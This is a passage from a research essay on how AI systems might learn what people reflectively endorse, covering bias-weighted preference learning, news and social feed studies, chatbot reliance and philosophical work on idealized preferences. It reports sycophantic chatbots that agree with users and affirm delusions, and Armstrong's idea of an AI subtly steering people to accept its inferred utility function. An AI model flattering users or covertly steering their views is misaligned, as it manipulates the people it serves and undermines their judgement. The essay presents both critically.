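Here θ is the level of suspicion at which a choice starts to lose much of its weight, and s controls how sharply the weight falls. If θ is 0.5 and s is 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of about 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets a β of about 0.02, so it has almost no influence on training.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions that tend to mislead people. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, a small language model gave the unbiased answer to 42.4% of test questions. Ordinary training on the simulated choices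 lowered this to about 1.7%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%.

The results depended heavily on whether the judging model could recognize the bias. For the 21 types of bias the model identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved results by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four types on which the model was close to guessing, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic for a language model to overrule what people say they prefer. They respond that they apply the method only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

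That defence is strong for Linda, since probability theory determines which answer is wrong, and the test questions came with correct answers. The smoker's order at eleven at night has no such answer, so someone would have to tell the judging model whether to treat it as a lapse, and the reluctant smoker and the contented one would disagree about that. A low β would also make the learner disregard the order without showing what the smoker wanted instead.

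Theoretical work has also described more precisely what behaviour leaves open. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies which reward functions are indistinguishable under several common models of behaviour, and how wrong each model can be before inferences based on it fail. It concludes that eliminating these problems is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A designer can use such results to decide which further observations to collect, but needs some other basis for deciding whose standard of error to use.

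### Building the standard from a person's own attitudes

In 2019 Armstrong proposed taking the missing standard from the person's own attitudes, including their preferences about their preferences. He starts with partial preferences, which are simple comparisons in a person's thinking, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. The earlier impossibility result does not apply to these comparisons because they are part of how the person thinks, not just patterns in their behaviour. Armstrong acknowledges that calling them the person's preferences is itself a normative assumption.

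At any moment a person has only a few of these comparisons in mind, so Armstrong would also include those they would make if asked a brief hypothetical question, as long as the question did not put them in an unusual state of mind or lead them through a long argument. A learner would group similar comparisons, extend them to new situations, and weight each by how strongly the person held it. It would then add them up into a single utility function. Preferences about preferences would adjust these weights, raising them for preferences the person endorses and lowering them for those they reject.

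Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reluctant smoker's desire to smoke has a weight of 6 and their desire to stay healthy a weight of 4. If their wish to be rid of the craving is strong enough to halve its weight, the desire for health is stronger, by 4 to 3. If the wish reduces the weight by only a tenth, the desire to smoke is still stronger, by 5.4 to 4. Under the simplest endorsement standard, by contrast, a rejected desire would not count at all. Armstrong wanted to prevent a vague wish to conform to some ideal from overruling a strong love for another person. His method partly accommodates Watson's complaint that higher-order desires have no special authority, because it gives them only limited influence, in proportion to their strength. But the designer still has to decide how large an adjustment a wish of a given strength should make, and for the reluctant smoker that decision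 can determine the result.

The proposal also leaves large problems unsolved. Each preference about preferences may refer only to those below it, to avoid circularity, but Armstrong had no satisfactory way to handle preferences that refer to themselves or to one another in a loop. The learner would also have to identify concepts such as "rich" or "free of the craving" in a person's mind, and extend them to situations the person had never imagined. One critic of the proposal doubted that standard machine learning could do this even for a preference for happy conscious beings to exist, since nobody knows how to tell which physical systems are conscious. Another thought that there were no "actual preferences" for the result to match, and that the aim should be to model people as they want others to model them.

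Armstrong put the chance that this approach would lead to safe AI at a little over 10%. He thought people might reject the finished utility function just because a machine had told them what they wanted, and he considered letting the AI subtly steer them towards accepting it. If a smoker endorsed the result because of this steering, their endorsement would not be evidence that the AI had inferred their preferences correctly.

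## Asking people what they endorse and acting on the answer

The most direct way to find out whether people endorse a desire is to ask them. Companies that run news feeds, social networks and chatbots can also compare the answers with detailed records of users' behaviour. Several groups of researchers have asked users what they would ideally want, or shown them their own behaviour and asked what they think of it. Some then built systems based on the answers.

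### Recommending what people would ideally read

The largest of these tests used news articles. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about articles. People rated from 0 to 100 how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers used these answers to train two sets of models, one for actual preferences and one for ideal ones. The models used a person's reactions to 42 of the posts to predict which of the other ten articles that person would rate highest. The predicted favourite was among the person's real top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for guessing.

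Another 6,488 people then reacted to the same 42 posts and received one recommendation each. Depending on their group, it was the article the first set of models predicted they would most want to read, the one the second set predicted they would ideally want to read, or one picked at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two sets of models produced different recommendations. For example, the first set was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the second was more likely to recommend personal finance tips.

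| | Article they would actually want | Article they would ideally want |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
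| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Scores without a percentage or dollar sign are averages on a seven-point scale. Everyone had to read the recommended article, so the later ratings include people who had not chosen to read it. Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

In these results, people wanted and liked the same article but endorsed a different one. They were more willing to read the scandal article and enjoyed it more, but felt the other article had benefited them more. A recommender designed only to maximize pleasure would have chosen the scandal article.

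The experiment involved little temptation, however. Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on the people in the first study who would have received two different recommendations. On average, the article chosen to match these people's ideal preference scored 15 points higher than the other article on ideal preference and only 4 points lower on actual preference. They would therefore have given up little by following their ideal, whereas the reluctant smoker would have to give up something they want far more. The researchers also picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed, so the study does not show how often the two differ in an ordinary feed.

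It is also unclear how much the ratings depended on the articles themselves. Before reading, people who received the ideal recommendation rated its expected benefit to them 0.69 points higher than the other group rated theirs. After reading, the gap was 0.71. People may have predicted accurately what each article would do for them, or they may have been expressing the same general opinion both times, that financial advice is good for you and gossip is not.

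The word "ideally" has more than one meaning too. Someone who would ideally read about pensions may wish they were more interested in pensions, which is a second-order desire. Or they may already be interested and wish they had a free afternoon, in which case their desires don't conflict. A learner should respond differently to these two people, because the first might welcome help in developing the interest, while the second needs the article on a Saturday.

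Khambatta and colleagues expected people who received the actual-preference article to be more likely to read similar ones in future, but found no such difference overall. Among people who had not wanted to read their article, those given the ideal one were slightly more inclined to read something similar, by about a quarter of a point. Trying what one would ideally want may therefore make it more appealing, although the researchers measured only intentions. The payments were also hypothetical, and almost half the people in a pilot study would have paid nothing. A company that relies on advertising might care more about the lost clicks than about the extra 35 cents people said they would pay.

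### What people want from a social media feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a feed that people already used. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. The users then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

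Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated its political choices lower, by 0.18. The tweets it chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left users feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, but this did not mean that they wanted its political tweets. Behaviour was a better guide to some preferences than to others, as with bread and cigarettes.

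Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a different feed, made up of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and made users happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed users less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other side.

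Harsanyi would have given users' hostile preferences no weight, but a feed that follows what people say they want does not exclude them. Milli and colleagues found a partial solution. Many tweets were tied because users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no". When the researchers broke the ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. A designer can therefore add a moral rule without overriding any preference users stated.

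Nobody used the simulated feed, so its effects over weeks or months are unknown. The choice of tweets was also narrow, and the engagement algorithm had selected about half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feed on X, formerly Twitter, with the general values of 715 American users in the autumn of 2024. They had a language model judge which values each post expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and societal security. They then measured how closely the posts matched the values users said they held. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of values were identical, and −1 that they were opposite.

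The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed but −0.15 for the ones the algorithm promoted, so the algorithm tended to favour values that mattered less to the user. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study again found a negative correlation for Democrats but a very small positive one for Republicans.

The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more of the same. They have not yet tested this explanation directly, and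 the data on individual behaviour covers only 961 actions by 149 people.

A designer could use such findings to decide which behaviour to trust, for example by having a learner count reposts as approval and give replies little weight. But a mismatch between someone's behaviour and their values does not show that they reject the behaviour. A person who values tolerance may think it important to argue with intolerant people, and may endorse all of their own replies. Asking people which values matter in life, as Epstein and colleagues did, comes close to Watson's idea of valuing but does not show which posts they want to see.

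### Drawing out preferences in conversation

A rating doesn't include the person's reasons, and they may have given it little thought. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) designed a system that interviews people about their judgements. In their first study, 21 people taught it what they meant by respectful behaviour. The participants watched a simulated character gather apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different character.

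The system sorted recordings of the character into groups and showed the participant a typical one from each. The participant said whether the behaviour was respectful and why. A language model then guessed which features had guided these judgements and suggested others for the participant to consider. The participant said which of them mattered and could go back and revise the earlier answers.

Next, the system looked for the recording it was least sure about and asked the participant to judge that one. It measured its uncertainty as follows:

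uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

The model's uncertainty was 0.9 if it gave the two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, but only 0.1 if it gave them 0.95 and 0.05. In the second case, another question about that recording would probably have added little information. Finally, the model used the whole conversation to label recordings that the conversation had not covered.

The conversation took about 16 minutes on average. Afterwards, adjusted for how often participants used each label, the system agreed with their own judgements 68% of the time. A version that collected explanations but offered no guesses or suggestions scored 59%. In a second study, nine people discussed whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The system scored 65% and the version without guesses or suggestions scored 53%.

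Conversation was not always the best method. In the study of cars, a simple neural network trained on 30 judgements from one person reached 79%. In the study of respect, similar networks reached only 59%, and a network trained on everyone's judgements together did no better than chance, because people had different ideas of respect. One participant cared only about whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features. Interviews therefore seem most useful when people disagree and each can judge only a few examples.

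A shopping assistant could interview the reluctant smoker in the same way. It might show the smoker several past orders, including one for a party and one placed alone at eleven at night, and ask which the smoker was glad to have made. If the smoker regretted only the orders placed alone at night, the assistant would learn that the smoker wanted to stop smoking when alone, but perhaps not to quit altogether. It could easily miss this if it relied on purchase records or asked only about "smoking less".

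But several participants revised their idea of respect after the system suggested a feature they had not thought of. Participants talked with the system before making the judgements used to test it, so its accuracy might partly reflect opinions it had helped to form. Blair and colleagues see these changes as a benefit of reflection, because people in unfamiliar situations often have to work out a preference rather than report one they already have.

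Edelman and colleagues would have the learner record the reasons behind a person's preferences at the end of such a conversation. A ranking can show that someone puts health above cigarettes, but not why, such as wanting to be there for their children. The reason matters when circumstances change. If a treatment would extend this person's life but keep them away from their family, a ranking with health at the top would support the treatment, but the reason behind it might not.

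They call their alternative "thick models of value", meaning structured descriptions of what people care about and how their values support one another. An assistant with such a model might work out that someone asking about health wants energy and joy, not just the longest possible life. They also criticize writing values down as ordinary text, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. They argue that plain text does not settle what counts as a value, so vague principles fail in new situations and political slogans can pass for values.

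Their argument also applies to surveys. A learner could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so it needs some idea of what values are like before it can choose good questions. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, it has to know to ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples. It may also exclude too much, because they want to separate values from tastes and addictions, and the contented smoker endorses smoking, which is both a taste and an addiction.

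### Chatbots that agree with their users

In conversation, what people like can conflict with what helps them think. Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people each discussed a problem in their own relationships with one of three chatbots. One affirmed what they thought, another challenged it, and the third was a popular chatbot with its default settings.

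People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one. It is less clear how much people benefited from being challenged, since they can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and may write more when contradicted simply to defend themselves.

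Lee attributes ordinary chatbots' agreeableness to training that rewards the answers people like, citing a 2023 Anthropic study and OpenAI's May 2025 analysis of what went wrong with GPT-4o. If people approve of agreement in the moment, training on their approval produces more agreement. Companies can counteract this. In a Georgia Tech simulation that Lee mentions, a single instruction not to simply agree reduced the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

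It is less clear that users would want the change. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose the other two to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

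Such a choice need not be a mistake. After a bad day, a person might want to feel understood, and still want that on reflection. But the conversation may have effects they would not want. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in which advice from agreeable chatbots left people more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologize. Chatbots were also 49% more likely than humans to affirm a person's existing view. Someone who hopes to make up with a friend could enjoy the conversation and rate it highly, then be dismayed to learn that it had made a reconciliation less likely.

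A rating of a single answer also can't show whether a person approves of relying on such answers. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam et al., 2026) cites a large analysis of conversations which found that users can give higher ratings to exchanges the researchers considered "disempowering". In some of these, the chatbot wrote personal messages for the user word for word, on matters that depended on the user's values. Someone who has been dreading writing to an estranged brother will probably be grateful for a finished draft. Their rating would reflect that relief without showing whether they wish they had found the words themselves.

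### Showing people how they use AI

Cheng and colleagues studied what people think of their reliance on AI once they can see the extent of it. They recruited 52 people in the United States who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and agreed to have their past messages analysed. The 140,834 messages dated back to December 2022.

A language model sorted the personal questions into two kinds. In the first, which Cheng and colleagues call using AI as an oracle, the user wanted the chatbot to supply a judgement, decision or finished message, as in "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" In the second, the user wanted help reaching their own view and might ask, for example, what could make criticism fair or unfair.

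Before seeing the results, participants described how they thought they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common type of request. Participants tended to underestimate how often they asked for judgements and overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking. When one of the oracle uses was among a person's top three, they left it out or ranked it near the bottom 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. This is a problem for any learner that relies on people's descriptions of themselves, because people can't consider whether they approve of a habit they haven't noticed.

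The participants then saw charts of their own use, with examples from their messages. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 about the right amount, and 4 less than they would like. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI for judgements, while 7 wanted to use it more and 6 planned no change. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

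Many people were therefore dissatisfied, but not a majority. The question about the right amount also covered AI use in general, so someone who answered "too much" might have been thinking of uses such as finding recipes. People also answered a separate question about how they wanted a chatbot to respond to personal questions. The most popular answer, with 24 votes, was an equal balance of direction and support. Another 22 people leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusions, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

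Preferences also changed with circumstances. One participant asked AI to make decisions when they were stressed or facing a big choice, but preferred to work things out alone once life returned to normal. Harsanyi's test would probably favour the preference they held when calm. However, a calm person might well approve of letting AI decide in a crisis, just as someone might give a friend their car keys before a party.

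A challenging chatbot may not reduce this kind of reliance. Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to an agreeable, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. A chatbot that always disagrees still gives a verdict, which may encourage people to ask for another.

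### How much a stated ideal proves

People may describe an ideal because it makes them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. To reduce this bias, Cheng and colleagues asked participants only about the benefits of AI, never mentioned possible harms, and replaced the word "oracle" with plainer descriptions. But few adults would be proud to choose "Tell me what to think or do" over "Help me work it out myself". The sample may also have been unusual, since only 52 of the 139 people who qualified completed the study.

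Some invented numbers show how much this bias can matter. Suppose that 90% of reluctant smokers would tell a shopping assistant that they would ideally smoke less, and that half of contented smokers would say the same because it is the respectable answer. If the assistant starts with even odds that a smoker is reluctant, this answer raises the odds to only 0.9:0.5, or 1.8:1 (a probability of about 0.64). In the earlier example, an attempt to quit raised them to 10:1.

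The less respectable answer is better evidence, because only 10% of reluctant smokers would say they are happy to go on smoking, compared with 50% of contented ones. This answer therefore moves the odds to 5:1 that the smoker is contented. A learner should give more weight to a stated ideal that doesn't make the person look good. Milli and colleagues' finding about hostility is fairly convincing for this reason, since people trying to seem fair-minded are unlikely to have asked for fewer tweets from their opponents while keeping tweets that attacked those opponents. A stated preference for financial advice over gossip is less informative, because people who wanted to seem sensible would say the same thing.

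An answer would be more informative if it had consequences. For example, the assistant could offer to delay every cigarette order by a day. If 60% of reluctant smokers accepted and only 5% of contented ones did, accepting would move even odds that a smoker is reluctant to 12:1. A refusal would be much weaker evidence, since a reluctant smoker might refuse because of a craving. Khambatta and colleagues suggest letting people set how often a feed shows them particular kinds of content. Someone who sets celebrity gossip to appear less often and keeps that setting for a month gives better evidence than someone who only rates it poorly in a survey.

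According to Milli and colleagues, many platforms already use surveys and "show less" buttons in ranking posts, and some have found that this helps keep users. But people answer surveys and press such buttons far less often than they click, so engagement still dominates the rankings. If a learner gave each answer the same weight as a click, the answers would hardly affect it.

Even a sincere answer may not express reflective endorsement, which requires a person to have considered the desire. Khambatta and colleagues asked people, just after they had read a short article, whether they felt better off. If asked just after smoking, the reluctant smoker might approve of the cigarette because the craving has gone and they don't yet regret it. Conversely, a person may find an argument with a challenging chatbot unpleasant at the time but be glad of it a week later.

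Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring considered approval, because their participants judged a long record of their own behaviour. But the participants gave their opinions soon after seeing the results, and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. Some of the plans to cut back may have been immediate reactions that would not last. The researchers did not measure whether anyone carried them out.

Waiting longer would help with moods but could create another problem, because using a system can change what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in a four-week trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Someone who approves of a chatbot after a month may do so partly because using it changed their preferences. It would be better to ask people before they start,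 several times while they use the system, and again after a break from it. If the answers differed, the learner would still have to decide which to follow.

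## Whether reflection gives a stable answer

A smoker may approve of smoking on Monday and disown it on Thursday. A learner could sometimes resolve the conflict by asking better questions, but the answers might still differ for three reasons. Designers can define good reflection in several reasonable ways, which may lead to different answers. Both the act of reflecting and the person's mood at the time can change a preference. The learner can also influence what the person comes to endorse.

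### No stored values to preserve

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that idealization may not pick out a single answer. He compared people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a part of its code reserved for its goal. An engineer could give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence and then check that the goal was still there. People have no such reserved place, only a tangle of desires, habits, beliefs and ways of thinking. Idealization is supposed to turn this tangle into a consistent set of values, but there is no earlier consistent set to compare the result with.

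There is also no outside standard for checking the idealized self's values. We can check someone's judgement of the time against a clock, but on the theories Carlsmith discusses, things are valuable for a person because their idealized self would value them. The idealized self therefore can't be wrong about what is valuable for that person. Yet some ways of producing an idealized self are plainly bad. For example, a surgeon could in principle rewire a person's brain to make them love eating bricks.

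Other cases are harder to classify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on them. Its readers think the book opened their eyes, while the altruist thinks it brainwashed them. A memoir by a cheerful lifelong smoker might have a similar effect on a reluctant smoker, and it isn't obvious whether the reluctant smoker's idealized self should have read it.

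Carlsmith doubts that it is enough for the idealized self to know everything, including the memoir. The order in which people encounter ideas can affect the conclusions they reach, just as their choice of partner can affect where they live, who their friends are and what they read. A mind that knew everything might also be too strange to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to create intricate patterns of light, for reasons the present Carlsmith could never understand, and who insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Facts also do not settle conflicts between desires, since a smoker who knew every fact about smoking would still have to decide how much pleasure to give up for how much health.

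A designer could let the person choose the procedure. But a smoker may trust calm deliberation in some moods and gut feeling in others, so they may not favour any single procedure. This approach also gives people's views about reflection authority over all their other attitudes, which raises Watson's question of why second-order volitions should outrank other desires. And it implies that people can't be wrong about how to reflect, even though someone might favour a procedure that never exposed them to unwelcome facts about lung disease.

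The designer can't avoid choosing a procedure by using the one that the person would favour after idealization, because finding this out already requires a procedure. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that would win a vote held under the best voting system. Requiring only that people approve of a procedure after going through it is too weak, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would be glad of the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't help much either. If ten copies of a person thought about each step for a thousand years, one could still ask why the designer chose ten copies rather than a hundred.

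All this damages a theory that defines what is valuable more than it affects someone with a particular decision to make. Carlsmith accepts that different procedures might converge, and that some vagueness may be harmless. For example, some people are definitely bald, even though the word "bald" has no exact boundary. Similarly, very few of his possible idealized selves would devote their resources to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, even if those selves disagreed about other things.

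This suggests that a learner should act only where many procedures agree. Suppose a reluctant smoker is about to order "light" cigarettes, mistakenly believing they are safe. Brandt, Harsanyi, Lewis and Railton all want people to know the relevant facts, so their theories support correcting the mistake. The theories agree less about cancelling the order. The smoker would not have placed it if calm, as Harsanyi requires, but Brandt's test might leave the craving intact, and Railton's adviser might prefer to wait until after a stressful month. The learner would therefore give the information without cancelling the order, which seems about right.

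But the rule's results depend on which procedures the designer lists. If eight of the ten were versions of calm, well-informed deliberation, their agreement would add little to the result of any one of them. The rule also assumes that it is clear what counts as not acting. For an assistant with a standing monthly order, not acting could mean delivering the cigarettes or waiting for the smoker to ask. The rule is better at excluding drastic measures than at choosing between ordinary ones.

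### Whether one mind could compare every life

Some philosophers doubt that the fully informed self is possible. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel argues that to compare possible lives, such a self would need to know what each was like for the person living it. This would require something like first-hand experience, because descriptions would not be enough. But some experiences depend on not having had others. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who does not know what other options society offers. Nobody who remembered living in those other ways could know what that life was like for that person.

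Sobel considers a way round this in which the idealized self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and at the end remembers them all at once. He doubts that this would produce a single settled judgement, because each life would have brought its own way of judging the others. The shock of remembering might also unbalance the idealized self. And a mind with so much experience might see an ordinary human life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

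Connie Rosati raises a related difficulty in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). What people can appreciate depends on their character, and different lives form different characters. A restless person may be unable to see what is good about a quiet life, and acquiring the patience to enjoy it may dull their taste for adventure. If we altered someone until they could appreciate every kind of life, they might no longer be recognizably the same person, and it would be unclear why the original person should take their advice.

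Smoking is a small example of this problem. Someone who has smoked since the age of fifteen has never been an adult non-smoker. After ten years without cigarettes they would know what that was like, but might barely remember how a craving felt. Lewis asks for the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with a thing, and the smoker may never be vividly acquainted with both conditions at once.

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, discuss a similar argument by the philosopher L. A. Paul about decisions such as whether to become a parent. Someone who now cares more about their career may care more about their family once they have a child, so they have to decide which preferences to go by. They also can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them. Paul concludes that they can't rationally decide by predicting how parenthood will feel, and suggests they instead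 ask whether they want to discover what it is like and who they will become.

Her critics reply that people can learn how good an experience is without knowing how it feels, by asking those who have had it. Strohmaier and Messerli also cite a study Messerli co-wrote, which found that people were no worse at predicting their happiness after life-changing experiences than after ordinary ones. A smoker can therefore learn a good deal from ex-smokers, though asking only them leaves out the people who tried to quit and failed.

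Sobel and Rosati raise serious objections to theories on which a person's good depends on comparing every life open to them. A learner rarely needs to make such a broad comparison. In the smoker's case, it may only need to compare next year with nicotine patches to next year without them, and people in each situation can tell the smoker what it is like.

### How giving reasons can mislead

Even a modest amount of reflection can go wrong. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed five posters to 43 female students at the University of Virginia. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. The others were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career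 plans. The experimenter then left each student alone to pick a poster to take home.

Among the students who had not given reasons, 95% chose one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had. About three and a half weeks later, a researcher phoned the students to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for. On a scale that combined these answers and had an average of zero, students who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others scored 0.26.

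Wilson and colleagues think that the students gave whatever reasons were easiest to put into words. The students wrote down about twice as many good points as bad for the humorous posters, but only slightly more good than bad for the paintings. They then adopted the opinions their reasons suggested. Over the following weeks the reasons faded, and the students went back to judging posters as they usually did.

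One result doesn't fit well with the explanation that giving reasons causes regret by changing people's choices. Among students who chose paintings, those who had given reasons were less satisfied than those who hadn't (−0.11 compared with 0.27, after adjusting for how much they had liked the poster beforehand). On that explanation, the two groups should have been equally satisfied. Only 14 students gave reasons and chose a painting, so the difference may be due to chance. It might also mean that examining a pleasure reduces it.

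*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports two earlier experiments that judged students' preferences by comparing them with expert opinion. In the first, 49 students rated strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters. In the second, 243 students considered which courses to take. But a student who disagrees with an expert about jam has not necessarily made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues make this criticism themselves, which is why they measured the students' own satisfaction in the poster study.

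They also warn against treating their results as a case against reflection in general. The students thought only briefly. However, in another of the group's studies, analysing reasons four times changed attitudes about as much as doing it once. In earlier research, people who focused on their feelings without trying to explain them did not change their attitudes in the same way. The damage also seemed greatest among students who had taken few art courses, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

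The results give a learner reason to doubt a single interview that asks people to justify their preferences. The system built by Blair and colleagues asks people for their reasons and then suggests others. A smoker in such an interview might mention the cost and the smell, which are easy to name, but not the five minutes alone on the balcony that they would miss most. Another might easily defend smoking as a way to relax but struggle to describe a vague unease about needing it. The learner could ask both how they feel about smoking before asking why, and repeat the first question a few weeks later. If the reasons have faded and the verdict has changed with them, the first verdict deserves less weight.

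### Why the calm self should decide

Harsanyi would presumably go by what a smoker prefers when free of craving. An experiment by Gary Badger and colleagues, described in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007), shows a weakness in this idea. The researchers studied 13 people who were being treated for heroin addiction with buprenorphine, a substitute drug. The patients made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose in five days' time, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The median value they placed on the extra dose was $35 just after taking buprenorphine and $60 just before, while they were craving it. When they were craving and could have the extra dose at once, the median was $75.

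The patients were thinking about the same future day in both moods. The craving patients' $60 was a better estimate of how much they would want the drug on that day than the satisfied patients' $35, because people offered $75 when they were in that condition. Calm people may therefore reason more carefully but know less about what it is like to be without the drug. A reluctant smoker who throws away their cigarettes after breakfast may likewise be underestimating how much they will want one later.

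The researchers concluded that satisfied patients underestimate the effect of going without. But a satisfied patient might predict the craving accurately and still refuse to pay for relief that they disapprove of wanting, just as a reluctant smoker might refuse to set aside money for next week's cigarettes. The prices alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Later work supports the basic effect of craving. *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* reports that when craving rose in people with opioid use disorder, they would pay more for goods and foods associated with their drug use, but not for other things they liked equally well. Researchers measured what they would pay shortly after their maintenance medication and about a day later. Changes in general mood did not explain the increase. Craving therefore seems to raise the value of particular things, rather than simply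 making people careless with money.

It is less clear whether craving also makes people more impatient. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review, describes a study by Giordano and colleagues that closely resembles Badger's and may have used the same patients. When their medication had worn off, the 13 patients discounted future money and future heroin more steeply. But another 13 people had dropped out, either by failing to provide drug-free urine samples or by not returning, so the results describe the patients best able to abstain. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* gives mixed results for smokers. In one study, 13 hours without nicotine made them more impatient for both cigarettes and money. In another, 24 hours without it made them more impatient for money but not for cigarettes.

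So we need a reason to side with the calm self other than that it sees more clearly. One possible reason is that cravings pass. *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (2013) describes the addictions that people complain of as a temporary preference for inferior rewards, combined with a failure to keep from repeatedly giving in to it, and traces the preference to hyperbolic discounting. But a heavy smoker may spend as much of the day craving a cigarette as not, so the calm self may not be the more permanent one. And calling the cigarette inferior already assumes the calm self's view, since the cigarette looks like the better option during the craving.

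The best case for the calm judgement is that the person may still accept it while craving. A reluctant smoker may badly want a cigarette at night and also want not to act on that desire, in which case the calm judgement is not being imposed on someone who disagrees. A smoker who gives their cigarettes to a friend and says that night, "I hate this, but don't give them back," has endorsed the arrangement in both moods. If the smoker instead sincerely says that night that the plan was foolish, the friend needs some other reason to keep the packet, such as the promise the smoker asked them to make.

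A learner could look for arrangements that people accept both when calm and when craving. It could show calm smokers what they wrote during their last three cravings before asking them to set a limit. During a later craving, it could ask whether they regret the limit. Many might refuse a complete ban at night but accept an hour's delay. This would not settle what they truly prefer, but it would keep them from making rules in one state without knowing what they want in the other.

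### Which self the learner should serve

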